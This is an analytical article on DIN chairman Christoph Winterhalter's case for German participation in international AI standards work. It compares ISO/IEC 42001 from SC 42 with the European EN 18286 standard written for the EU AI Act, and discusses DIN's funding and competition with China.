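# Christoph Winterhalter on international AI standards: ISO/IEC SC 42 and competition with the United States and China

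## Who Winterhalter is and how AI standards are made

Christoph Winterhalter chairs the executive board of DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, which represents Germany in the European and international organisations that write technical standards. He argues that Germany must help write the international standards for artificial intelligence (AI) or leave the rules to others, above all China. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for AI systems but leaves much of the technical detail to standards, and DIN wants those standards to build on the work of an international committee, SC 42. Whether this is good advice depends a good deal on who drafts a standard, who votes on it, and what a company loses by ignoring it.

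Winterhalter has led DIN since July 2016. Since 2017 he has also represented Germany on the administrative board of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and on the Council of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, according to DIN's *Executive Board*. CEN's members elected him Vice-President Policy from 1 January 2018. DIN's *Winterhalter elected Vice-President Policy of CEN* (2018) describes a two-year term covering CEN's political strategy and international relations, but he stayed until 2021. The warning about China comes from someone who was involved in Europe's relationship with it during those years: he headed a task force on China for CEN and its electrotechnical sister organisation, CENELEC, and worked on cooperation with the Chinese standards authority.

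In September 2021 the ISO General Assembly elected him as its own Vice-President Policy, responsible for ISO's strategy up to 2030, according to DIN's *Christoph Winterhalter elected as ISO-Vice President Policy* (2021). He held that post from January 2022 to the end of 2025. According to CEN's list of board members, he returned as its Vice-President Policy in January 2026 for two years. He also chairs an ISO advisory group on information technology, and a joint committee preparing to move ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, from selling documents to providing digital services tailored to each customer. He remains chairman at DIN. These are policy posts and don't involve drafting AI standards, which is the work of experts in committees.

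### From proposal to published standard

A technical standard is a document in which interested parties agree on requirements, methods or terms, such as the dimensions of a screw thread or the steps of a risk assessment. Standards are voluntary by default. DIN's *An introduction to standardization* explains that they become binding when the parties to a contract write them in or when legislation requires their use. A large buyer can put a standard into its purchasing terms, and suppliers who want its business must then meet that standard.

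Many documents are called standards, including those that industry consortia publish in competition with the official bodies. *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of DIN's information technology committee, reserves the German word *Norm* for a document that has passed a public objection procedure. Anyone may object to the draft within a fixed period, usually four months. The report classes any document with a narrower consensus as a specification, which is quicker to produce.

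Work on an international standard begins at the national level. *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene* (Höhndorf, 2023), a set of slides from the then deputy chair of Germany's AI standards committee, outlines the process from the German side. Experts from companies, universities, public agencies and other interested groups meet in a national mirror committee, which shadows a European or international committee and agrees the country's position. Delegates take that position to the international committee's plenary meetings, held two or three times a year. Other experts join the working groups, which write the standards and meet as often as monthly. These experts mostly bring contributions that the national committee has already discussed.

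Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared procedural rules, a new project needs approval from two thirds of the participating members that vote. In a large committee, at least five of them must also promise to send experts. The working group writes a text, and the committee circulates it for comments as a committee draft. The national bodies then vote on a draft international standard. It passes if two thirds of the participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A final draft may follow before publication.

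Höhndorf's list of SC 42 projects from May 2023 includes several that were still in development. ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI, was a draft international standard, which ISO and IEC published that December. A companion document for the bodies that certify organisations against the standard was still a committee draft in May, and one on assessing the impact of AI systems was only an approved work item.

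Each country has one vote, so Germany's counts as much as China's or Luxembourg's. A large country therefore cannot outvote the rest, and it has a better chance of influence earlier, when somebody has to propose the project and write the first text. A country with no experts in the working group can still comment and vote, but on wording that others chose. This part of Winterhalter's argument follows from the procedure alone. The procedure does not show how much the wording of an AI standard matters once it exists, or whether German experts are in fact missing from the working groups.

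### The three AI committees

Germany's committee on AI dates from January 2018. In 2021 it became a joint committee of DIN and the DKE, the German commission for electrical and information technology standards, which represents the country in CENELEC and the IEC. By November 2022 it had more than 100 experts. According to Höhndorf, it agrees the German position for both the European and the international AI committee and proposes new projects at every level. Since the same group prepares the German position for both, it is easy to see why DIN would like the two committees to produce matching texts.

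SC 42, in full ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is a subcommittee of the joint committee that ISO and the IEC run for information technology. According to DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Artificial intelligence*, its remit is to be the focus of the joint committee's AI programme and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. Höhndorf's slides list 36 participating members in 2023, including the United States, China, Germany, Russia, Kenya and Rwanda.

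SC 42's European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has a broader remit. According to DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence*, the committee produces standards on AI and the related use of data, advises other committees, and considers adopting international standards such as those of SC 42. Its output must also meet European market and social needs and "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". SC 42 has no such duty to any legislature, and could hardly have one when its members include both the United States and China. JTC 21 may therefore find that a respectable international standard exists but was written for a different purpose from the EU's.

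The standards bodies' general rule in such cases is to favour the international text. Höhndorf cites a World Trade Organization recommendation that regional and national bodies adopt international standards unchanged, and the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements, which apply the principle in Europe. European committees write their own standard where no international work exists or where particular concerns justify one. In 2023 much of JTC 21's programme consisted of adoptions from SC 42, including its AI terminology, its framework for machine learning systems and ISO/IEC 42001.

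DIN's information technology committee ranks its work in the same order. International standards have the highest priority, European projects get support when there is a demonstrated European need, and national projects mostly serve to prepare international proposals. DIN's wish to build European AI standards on SC 42's work therefore seems to come from this general policy more than from a conclusion about AI. The approach may still be right for AI, but showing that requires evidence about the texts of the standards.

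### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

CEN and CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026) teaches new committee officers that, under EU product law, public authorities set mandatory goals and private organisations write voluntary standards on how to reach them. This approach long predates AI and covers products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. CEN and CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026) puts the number of standards with this special legal role at more than 3,000.

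The European Commission first sends the European standards organisations a formal request for standards that support a particular law. If they accept, a technical committee writes the text and the national bodies vote on it. The resulting harmonised standard has no special effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A product that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

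A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, but it then has to work out what the law requires and persuade an authority that it got the answer right. This is slow and risky, so most firms would rather buy the standard. A harmonised standard is voluntary in law but less so in practice, so it matters who writes it. EU legislators evidently agreed, and in 2022 they amended the regulation that governs the process so that only representatives of national standards bodies can make decisions on the Commission's requests.

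Risk management shows how the steps work for AI. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them and test whether the measures work. The article doesn't prescribe a method. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, and they assigned the work to JTC 21.

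SC 42 already had a guidance document on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, and Höhndorf's slides from that month list its adoption as a European standard among JTC 21's projects. Adoption alone would only give it a European number. To carry a presumption of conformity with Article 9, a standard has to meet the Commission's request and appear in the Official Journal, and JTC 21 took up a separate European text on risk management for that purpose. If the national bodies approve that text and the Commission cites it, a provider that follows it can rely on the presumption, but only for the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers. JTC 21 also took on EN 18286 for the Act's rules on quality management, a field close to that of ISO/IEC 42001.

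DIN says in its annual report for 2025 that reaching consensus on the AI Act standards is still considerably difficult and that the work cannot meet the Commission's deadline. Both sides of the argument about SC 42 can cite this delay. Those who favour international standards can say that Europe should have used the existing ones. Their opponents can reply that the hard part was always making the standards fit the law, which the existing texts would not have done.

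### DIN's contract, its income and its chairman's interest

DIN is a private, non-profit association that had 4,193 member organisations in April 2026. Its public role rests on a June 1975 contract with the federal government. According to DIN's summary of the contract, the government recognises DIN as the national standards body and commits to using DIN standards in its own administration and purchasing, while DIN must take account of the public interest.

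That duty places some constraints on DIN. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, explains in *50th anniversary of the contract between DIN and the German government* (2025) that where consensus is lacking, a German committee may not decide against the unanimous vote of any one stakeholder group. Government requests for standards take priority, and DIN receives public money in return. KAN also notes that other countries nationalised their standards bodies or bound them by legislation around the time of the contract, whereas DIN kept its autonomy and its dependence on industry funding.

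Most of the money comes from DIN's own business. For 2023, DIN's *Finanzierung der Normung und Standardisierung* breaks its income down as follows:

| Source of income | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|
| DIN's own earnings, chiefly licence income from selling standards | 58.8% |
| Project funds from industry | 17.8% |
| Project funds from the public sector | 13.8% |
| Membership fees | 9.6% |

DIN charges for experts to take part. According to DIN, under its current model a large company or a non-member pays €1,350 a year for each expert with one or two committee seats, rising to €16,200 for an expert with fifteen or more. Ordinary consumers and people from public bodies and public research institutes are exempt. When DIN runs the secretariat (the administrative leadership) of a European or international committee, it recovers the cost through service contracts with the interested parties.

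Those contracts don't always cover the costs. In 2025 the information technology committee could not close its funding gap, and its steering group considered giving up the secretariat of the European committee on cybersecurity. A national strategy forum on standardisation learned of this, and more money became available. An appeal to Germany's place in international standard-setting can therefore affect DIN's budget.

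DIN also lobbies openly. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, *DIN Deutsches Institut für Normung e.V*, 2026) describes efforts to have laws refer to standards for technical detail. Winterhalter is one of eleven people listed there who lobby in person. DIN reported spending a little over €1.13 million on this work in 2025, up from roughly €710,000 the year before, according to the Bundestag's *DIN Deutsches Institut für Normung e.V* (2025). Its public grants for 2025 include between €220,000 and €230,000 from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia for AI standardisation, far less than the roughly €3.4 million the federal economics ministry gave for technology transfer.

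Winterhalter draws no profit from any of this. Under DIN's statutes, the *Satzung* (2025), he is a salaried, full-time executive whom a board of up to 46 people from the interested groups appoints and can dismiss. But DIN earns more when more standards exist and more laws refer to them, and it needs companies and ministries to believe that committee work is worth paying for. DIN's budget therefore gives him a reason to tell Berlin that AI standards matter, and his testimony that they matter a great deal deserves some skepticism. His narrower claim about SC 42 deserves less, since DIN takes part in both European and international work and its income gives it no obvious reason to prefer one committee's text.

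## What Winterhalter and DIN have said about AI standards

Winterhalter has said little in public about AI standards, mostly a sentence or two at a time in press releases and forewords. He names neither SC 42 nor ISO/IEC 42001 in his press statements on AI, two forewords he co-signed or the published account of a newspaper interview. DIN's explicit case for SC 42 comes from his colleague Sibylle Gabler, who runs DIN's external relations. Her case depends on a claim about how Europe writes its standards. He makes no such claim in those texts, so his warning about China could be right even if she is wrong about that.

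### The two roadmaps

In October 2019, DIN, the DKE and the federal economics ministry gathered about 300 people in Berlin to start work on a roadmap for AI standards, a survey of existing and missing standards. Winterhalter opened the event and did not mention any rival country. According to DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* (2019), he wanted a reliable framework that would open the global market to German companies, especially smaller ones, and promote European values in AI.

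DIN and DKE published the first edition, *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in November 2020. It was written by 185 authors, with 88 other participants, in seven working groups. Wolfgang Wahlster, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, chaired the steering group. DIN's *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) lists the group's members, who came from three federal ministries, the Bundestag, research institutes, companies such as Siemens and Bosch, and the German subsidiaries of Microsoft and IBM. The German interest, as DIN organises it, therefore includes American companies with German offices, which makes it hard to treat AI standards as a contest between countries.

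The working groups found more than 70 places where AI needed a standard, and the steering group adopted five recommendations. One was a common model for describing data, so that AI systems from different companies in a supply chain could exchange data. Another was a quick initial check of whether an AI system could endanger anyone's rights, which would leave developers of harmless applications alone. The rest called for a basic security standard, a national programme to develop tests for trustworthy AI, and the study of practical applications to see what else needed a standard.

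The appeal for Germans to join international committees came at the end of the summary, not in any of the five. DIN and DKE wrote there that only early and comprehensive involvement, above all in European and international work, would strengthen Germany as an exporter.

In their foreword, Winterhalter and Wahlster asked readers to help develop international standards for the safe use of "AI made in Germany" according to European values. They put the annual savings from standards in Germany at €17 billion. That figure covers standards of every kind, and it supports having standards more than helping to write them, because a German factory saves money from a common screw thread no matter who drafted the standard.

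The second edition, DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was a larger undertaking, in which more than 570 experts identified 116 standardization needs. The EU was negotiating the AI Act by then, and the first of the roadmap's six recommendations was a certification programme for trustworthy AI systems. The other five dealt with data quality, the role of humans in AI systems, medical systems that keep learning after release, safe AI in transport, and shared data standards.

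This time Winterhalter and Wahlster themselves wrote that Germany had to bring AI experts into its own standards bodies and strengthen German participation in the international ones if it wanted international AI standards to take adequate account of its interests. This is the clearest version of the argument that Winterhalter has signed, though he signed it jointly with Wahlster.

In the foreword, however, the two men called Germany the clear leader in industrial AI and wrote that colleagues in the United States and China agreed. They thought other countries were ahead in some areas mostly because Germany had chosen not to compete there, as with the surveillance of civilians, personalised online advertising and fully autonomous weapons. They did not mention large language models, in which American companies already had a considerable lead.

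Robert Habeck, then economics minister, made the case more directly in his greeting for the same edition. He argued that international standards would define the future global market for AI, so anyone who wanted to compete in it had to help shape them. The governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to do more of this work. The argument was therefore government policy by 2022, and DIN's interest in more standards work cannot fully explain why it was made.

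### The warning about China

By 2021 DIN was describing China as a competitor. In a text for a discussion series that autumn, DIN and DKE wrote that people had long regarded standardisation as unpolitical and that China's rise was changing this. They said the Chinese government had recognised standards as a tool for steering new technologies and trade, was putting immense resources into standardisation, and was bringing its national standards into international exchange. They also asked how Germany could respond.

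Gabler had compared the American, Chinese and European standards systems for the Bundestag in June of that year. One slide in Gabler (2021) is headed "Wer die Norm macht, hat den Markt", or "whoever makes the standard has the market". According to Gabler, some 600 organisations write standards in the United States, and the best standard wins. Americans work intensively in ISO and the IEC but have no structured way of adopting the results at home. The Chinese state directs its system from the top. European countries adopt international standards, and a European standard replaces the national ones.

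This difference gives Europeans a better reason to care about ISO than the slogan does. A European delegation that dislikes an international standard it helped write is more likely to see it adopted at home, as a European standard, than an American delegation, whose home market may never use it.

Winterhalter's own warnings appear in *Ohne Normen und Standards geht es nicht*, an undated DIN background text for the press. It was probably written after October 2019, when DIN said it had 33,500 experts in its committees, because it puts the number at about 37,500. In it Winterhalter says that Germany must not let others, whom he doesn't name, overtake it in setting international standards for future fields. He also says that the companies now setting the course for AI will have a role in it later.

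osna.fm's *Germany Risks Falling Behind in Tech Standards Race* summarizes in English an interview Winterhalter gave to the *Tagesspiegel*, a Berlin newspaper. According to this account, he said that Chinese representatives increasingly dominate the key committees for the digital economy and that this puts German companies under pressure. He asked whether it was enough for Germany to lead in diesel engines while leaving the lead in AI to China. The account is undated, but it gives his title as an ISO vice president, which suggests a date between 2022 and 2025.

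The comparison doesn't distinguish between leading a technology and leading the committee that writes its standards. Germany can send good people to a committee on engines because its companies have employed engine specialists for generations. It has fewer AI companies to draw on, and an appeal from DIN will not create more. "Dominate" is also vague. It could mean chairing committees, running their secretariats, proposing projects or filling the working groups, and none of these gives a country more than one vote on the final text.

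In a release from idw, a German science news service, one speaker warned that Chinese and American companies were aggressively setting standards in semiconductors, telecommunications, internet technology and AI. Winterhalter added, more generally, that ideas and research results do not create a market by themselves. He said companies have to take them up and spread them, and standards help by creating trust.

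His more recent statements have mostly concerned other subjects. In September 2025 he gave the news service Table.Briefings an interview on the trade agreement between the EU and the United States. A month later, according to VDE's *Technical rules as part of the modernization agenda* (2025), he defended standards against the charge of bureaucracy, arguing that they make laws understandable. In June 2026 he commented on a survey about digital product passports, the electronic records that are to accompany goods along supply chains. DIN has continued to warn about digital technology. Its *Deutschland bleibt weltweit führend beim Engagement in der internationalen Normung* (2026), which announced its latest count of committee leadership, said that Germany still led overall but had to catch up in digital fields.

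### Gabler's case for SC 42

DIN's fullest public statement linking SC 42 to the AI Act is *Standardisation meets global competition* (2026), an article Gabler wrote for KAN, the occupational safety commission. The byline describes her as a member of DIN's executive board, but DIN's organisation chart of April 2026 lists only Winterhalter and the finance chief, Daniel Schmidt, as board members and shows Gabler as head of external relations.

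Gabler calls SC 42 the key international committee for AI standards. She writes that it is working on requirements for AI-assisted decisions, the analysis of risks from algorithms and the reliability of safety-critical automated processes. The European standards for the AI Act, she adds, often build on international ones or refer to them, "with the selective addition of European requirements". A safety expert who wants to influence what the AI Act will require of factories should therefore start at SC 42, before the European committee takes up the text.

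Gabler cites EN ISO 12100, the standard on assessing the risks of machinery, as a precedent and describes it as the international benchmark. It shows that Europeans can write their approach to safety into a global standard. But European manufacturers were already strong in machinery, and Gabler herself says that Europe is well placed in established industries and faces stronger competition in digital ones.

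She is also ambivalent about speed. She writes that other countries often set the agenda before Europe has agreed on a position, and that early positions are decisive. Yet she concludes that the standard that prevails will be the one that opens markets, fits with regulation and earns trust, rather than the fastest. Perhaps she means that Europe should start early and finish carefully, which is sensible advice. But a slower and better European standard could then still win, and falling behind at the start would matter less than she and Winterhalter suggest.

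### The argument step by step

Together, the statements make up a five-step argument. Nobody at DIN has presented it in quite this form, and Winterhalter has made only some of the points.

| Step | Who has made it |
|---|---|
| Standards shape markets | Winterhalter, alone and with Wahlster; Gabler |
| Committees are settling the standards for AI now | Winterhalter; Gabler |
| European standards draw on international ones | Gabler |
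| German experts must therefore take part early | Winterhalter with Wahlster; Gabler |
| Otherwise others will set the terms | Winterhalter, naming China; Gabler, naming the United States and China |

How much a standard shapes a market depends on its subject. A standard for a charging plug can favour the company that already makes the plug. ISO/IEC 42001 covers management, and a Chinese developer can write policies and keep records as well as a German one. In its background text, DIN makes the more modest claim that a company that helped draft a standard can adapt its products and processes from the beginning, while others have to wait and see. That head start is useful, particularly if the standard spreads worldwide, but it falls far short of controlling the market.

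The claim about timing has some support. China's market regulator, for example, says China is leading the development of 78 international AI standards, according to the state media report *China führt Entwicklung von 78 internationalen Standards für KI an* (2026). But DIN has been urging early involvement since 2020, and part of that early period has passed, since ISO/IEC 42001 came out in 2023. Latecomers get another chance because DIN reviews its standards at least every five years and can revise or withdraw them. It is still better to take part from the start, because anyone who waits for a review will be arguing against a text that companies have already paid to implement.

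Inside Europe, the argument depends on its third step, which is Gabler's. The route she describes does exist, since DIN published the German edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in August 2026. But if SC 42's texts need heavy rewriting to serve the AI Act, influence in SC 42 will give less influence over the rules at home. Winterhalter's argument about exports would still hold, because a German company selling in Brazil or Japan may find an SC 42 standard in a customer's contract whatever the EU decides.

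DIN has evidence that too few companies take part in standards work, but that evidence doesn't cover AI. In the June 2026 survey on product passports, DIN and DKE found that companies saw an important role for standards, yet only about 11% of respondents had been active in the relevant standards bodies, mostly at the national or European level. One likely reason is that a company can use a standard whether or not it paid an engineer to help write it, so each company has reason to leave the work to others. A warning about the national interest does little to change that incentive.

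The last step of Winterhalter's argument is the weakest as he puts it. Without a German expert in SC 42, French, Dutch or Irish experts could still defend many of the same positions. China and the United States also often want different things. If Germany stayed away, the European side would lose some influence and expertise, and German companies would lose their head start, but China would need much more than that to set the terms alone.

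### European values in a global committee

Since 2019 Winterhalter has wanted AI standards to open world markets and reflect European values. SC 42 is well suited to opening markets but less suited to promoting European values, because its members include countries with very different views of what governments may do with AI. A text that enough members will vote for may contain little that is distinctively European.

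Agreement is easier on some subjects than on others. Suppose SC 42 wrote a standard on how to measure the error rate of a face recognition system. German and Chinese delegates could agree on the test even if their governments disagreed about whether police should scan crowds, because the standard would leave that question to the law. Agreement is harder when a standard has to settle how much risk is acceptable, or whether harm to a person's rights counts as a risk.

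DIN mainly argues for participation in international standards work. In their March 2026 paper on digital sovereignty, DIN and DKE argue that bringing European interests into ISO and the IEC strengthens European industry's ability to compete. Participation works better for interests than for values, because a delegation can trade one technical preference for another but cannot easily compromise on a fundamental right. Good experts can get European concerns onto the agenda and into the draft, but other members can still remove them from the text.

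The European additions that Gabler mentions are the fallback for such cases. Europe would adopt the international text and add what its own law requires. This would be reasonable if the additions really are selective, because a company could do most of the work once and a little more for the EU. If they make up most of the document, the company has two standards to follow and the common text saves it very little work.

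DIN also opposed a blanket legal ban on participation in European cybersecurity standards work, in a May 2026 position paper on the EU's planned new cybersecurity law. It argued that the existing transparent, inclusive and consensus-based system could deal with non-technical risks, a term that in cybersecurity usually covers influence by foreign states. If consensus gives that much protection, Chinese leadership of an ISO committee should worry DIN less than Winterhalter's interview suggests. However, European countries cannot settle a vote among themselves in ISO, as they can in the European bodies.

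## What comparing ISO/IEC 42001 with EU law shows

JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. In October 2026 it became the first standard that the Commission had cited under the Act. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations should manage AI, had appeared in December 2023, when the Act was nearly finished. If European AI standards mostly consist of SC 42's texts with selective additions, as Gabler describes, JTC 21 should have been able to adapt it easily.

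### How an international standard becomes a European one

The Vienna Agreement of 1991, between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, between the IEC and CENELEC, favour international texts. They also let the bodies decide which side leads a project and vote on the same text in both organisations at once, which saves duplicate work. But the agreements don't bind the European Commission, which reviews the substance of each harmonised standard against the AI Act before citing it.

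The simplest route is to adopt the international standard unchanged. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard this way in March 2026, according to Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). BSI, the British standards body, states in *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) that the text has no technical differences from the 2023 original. The catalogue entry of the Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), lists "None" under "Directives or regulations", so the adoption did not improve a company's position under the AI Act.

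Modified adoption keeps the international text but changes or supplements it for Europe. It is the route closest to Gabler's description. According to the webinar slides in DIN/DKE's *Europäische KI-Normung* (2024), JTC 21 chair Sebastian Hallensleben presented it in July 2024 as an innovative procedure that CEN and CENELEC had approved. However, the overview of AI Act standards in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft from October 2025, contains no evident example of it.

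JTC 21 can also write its own text and refer to international standards where they help. It has done this for most of the important work. In the draft's overview, the main standards on risk management, data quality, trustworthiness and cybersecurity are all European documents. International texts appear only among the four supporting standards, two of which have ISO/IEC numbers, one on logging events in an AI system and one on measuring the accuracy of language software.

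### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it describes how an organisation should run itself rather than how a product should perform. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so both the company that builds a diagnostic tool and the hospital that buys it can follow the standard. Its main clauses have the same outline as those of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, from leadership and planning to performance evaluation and improvement.

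A company first decides which of its activities the system will cover. Top management adopts an AI policy, sets objectives and assigns responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks of the company's AI work and its possible consequences for individuals and society, and choose measures to deal with them. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and the reporting of concerns. The company compares its measures with this list and explains why it has left out any of the controls. From then on it keeps records, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong.

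A certificate means that an outside auditor examined this system and found that it met the standard within a stated scope. The auditor checks whether the processes exist and people follow them. The standard sets no limit on how often the company's software may be wrong. A careful process ought to catch a badly biased product, but a buyer learns only about the process from the certificate.

### Whose risk counts, and who chooses the measures

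Hallensleben told the 2024 webinar that adopting international standards was the preferred route but had not been workable for ISO/IEC 42001. According to the slides, the EU had rejected adoption early on because the standard did not fit the Act in several respects.

One difference was the meaning of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 follows ISO's general risk management guidance, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act requires the product safety concept, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under the ISO concept, a company that wants to grow may list a delayed product launch as a risk, and may list unfair treatment of job applicants mainly because they could sue. Under the product safety concept, the delay is not a risk, but the unfair treatment is, even if nobody sues.

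The contrast is less sharp in practice than on Hallensleben's slide, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to assess the consequences for people outside it. But the company uses this assessment in a system whose criteria it sets itself, and that system covers the organisation, whereas the Act regulates each product on the market.

The Act also needs requirements that an authority can measure and enforce, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 describes good practice. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the European draft, Adam Leon Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not let providers pick from a list of controls as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Otherwise, a company could choose its own controls and still have the presumption of conformity, so authorities would have to presume that its choice satisfied the law. Smith reports that by May 2024 the Commission's AI Office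 had signalled that the international standard did not entirely match the Act as adopted.

Hallensleben's account is credible here because he wanted to adopt international standards wherever possible, partly to save the European committees' limited capacity. According to DIN's project entry, JTC 21 did begin adopting ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2025, but as an ordinary voluntary standard with no role under the Act.

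Gabler's phrase "selective addition" doesn't describe this case well. To make ISO/IEC 42001 fit Article 17, JTC 21 would have had to replace its concept of risk, shift its focus from the organisation to the product and remove the free choice of controls. That would have left mainly the general management clauses, whose outline SC 42 had taken from ISO's template for all its management standards.

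### What EN 18286 adds

The 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the AI Act. According to a note in the draft, this differs from ISO 9001, where quality also depends on customers' expectations. Harm includes interference with a person's fundamental rights and can be physical, psychological or economic. The severity of a risk to rights depends on factors such as how many people it affects, whether they include children, and whether the damage can be undone.

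Article 17 lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, and the draft matches each to its own clauses. A provider has to write a strategy for complying with the Act, control the design of each system, and test it before, during and after development. It must also manage its data and suppliers, monitor how the system performs once customers use it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. In the draft's comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, the compliance strategy and the whole chapter on what happens after release have no counterpart in that standard's main clauses, although some of its optional controls touch on the same subjects.

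JTC 21 still borrowed from SC 42. According to notes in the draft, the passages on top management, quality policy, objectives and the reporting of concerns are modified from ISO/IEC 42001. The definitions of machine learning terms come from SC 42's terminology standard, though the definition of an AI system comes from the Act.

Peter Deussen of Microsoft, who chaired the German AI committee, told the webinar that the quality standard was also borrowing from ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices. He expected the European risk management standard to largely follow ISO 14971, on the risks of medical devices. European AI standards therefore build on international standards, but SC 42 did not write all of those international standards. A safety expert who took Gabler's advice and started at SC 42 could have missed ISO 14971, the text that mattered most for risk management.

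CEN and CENELEC circulated the draft of EN 18286 for comment from October 2025 to January 2026 and adopted the standard on 12 July. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to comply with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. In the draft, the clause on risk management counted towards this presumption only if the provider's risk management system complied with Article 9, and JTC 21 had not finished its standard for that article.

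The other standards are late too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and lists the remaining standards as still under development. The Commission had tried to help by joining JTC 21's meetings, and its Joint Research Centre supplied regular analyses to make agreement easier. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

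EU legislators then passed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

### A certified maker of CV-screening software

Suppose a company in Hamburg sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists hiring as an example of a high-risk use, so the December 2027 date applies. The certificate gives the company a head start because it already has responsible managers, trained staff, controlled documents and regular audits. The table shows roughly what it would still have to do.

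| Subject | What the company probably has | What the AI Act still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A risk register and an assessment of effects on people | Risk management for this product, covering applicants' health, safety and rights |
| Data | Data procedures that it chose itself | Evidence that the training data suit the purpose and that it checked them for bias |
| Testing | Test records of a kind it chose itself | Evidence of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
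| Customers | General rules for communication | Instructions for employers and a design that lets a person oversee the ranking |
| After sale | Reviews of its management system | Monitoring of the software in use and reports of serious incidents |

Say the company finds that its software ranks people with career breaks lower, which puts more women than men at a disadvantage. To keep its certificate, it has to follow its own procedure, decide what to do and record the decision. Under the Act, it must treat the ranking as a possible harm to applicants, reduce that harm and test whether the change worked. It must also include the results in the technical documentation and tell employers about any remaining limits.

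The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 calls for test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting a result, but it doesn't supply the limits. The company would still decide how large a gap between men and women it could defend, so the European text also leaves it some discretion. The difference is that the company has to set the limit in its test plan, and an authority can challenge that limit.

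If the company follows EN 18286, it is presumed to comply with Article 17. But it has to gather its own evidence on risk, data, accuracy and human oversight until the Commission cites the standards for those areas.

For most high-risk systems, including this one, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Smith notes that only certain biometric systems need an outside body to assess the quality management system. The Hamburg company would therefore have an independent certificate for its organisation but only its own declaration for its product, so an employer who wanted an independent opinion of the software would have to request a separate assessment.

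### Rights, costs and who writes the text

Critics of using international standards in the EU object that they protect fundamental rights less well. SC 42's members share no charter of rights, and a concept of risk centred on the organisation can make the people a system affects a secondary concern. Once a standard gives a presumption of conformity, authorities also find it hard to question compliance that rests on weak wording. The Commission evidently saw the danger, since according to Smith its request told JTC 21 to consider international standards that were consistent with the Union's values and fundamental rights.

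The comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 supports the objection, but a European text can be weak too. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 says providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. It gives recruitment software as an example and calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential" in that case, but examples are not binding. The Hamburg company could therefore have fully complied with that draft without speaking to any applicant or trade union.

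Europe's advantage may lie more in who can take part and who checks the result. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations in JTC 21 that can comment on drafts, including the European Trade Union Confederation. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

A non-governmental organisation still complained that the Commission had not done enough to make private standards bodies transparent, inclusive and accountable. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of the standards was meaningful, but urged more openness. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision. The complaint would have more force against SC 42, whose work no EU institution commissions.

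Supporters of international standards reply that separate European texts raise costs and split markets. If the Hamburg company also sells in Japan, a customer there may ask for ISO/IEC 42001 while German authorities check compliance with Article 17. The company then has to explain its risks in two sets of terms and perhaps pay for two sets of audits. JTC 21 tried to limit these problems by matching its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and by letting providers add the new requirements to a system they already have.

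But much of the extra cost comes from the law. The company must monitor its software after sale and report serious incidents whether or not EN 18286 exists. If JTC 21 had simply adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the Commission would presumably have declined to cite it, and every provider would have had to work out for itself how to comply with Article 17. The reply is strongest where the two standards express the same duty in different words, as in the general management clauses, because a common text would save money there.

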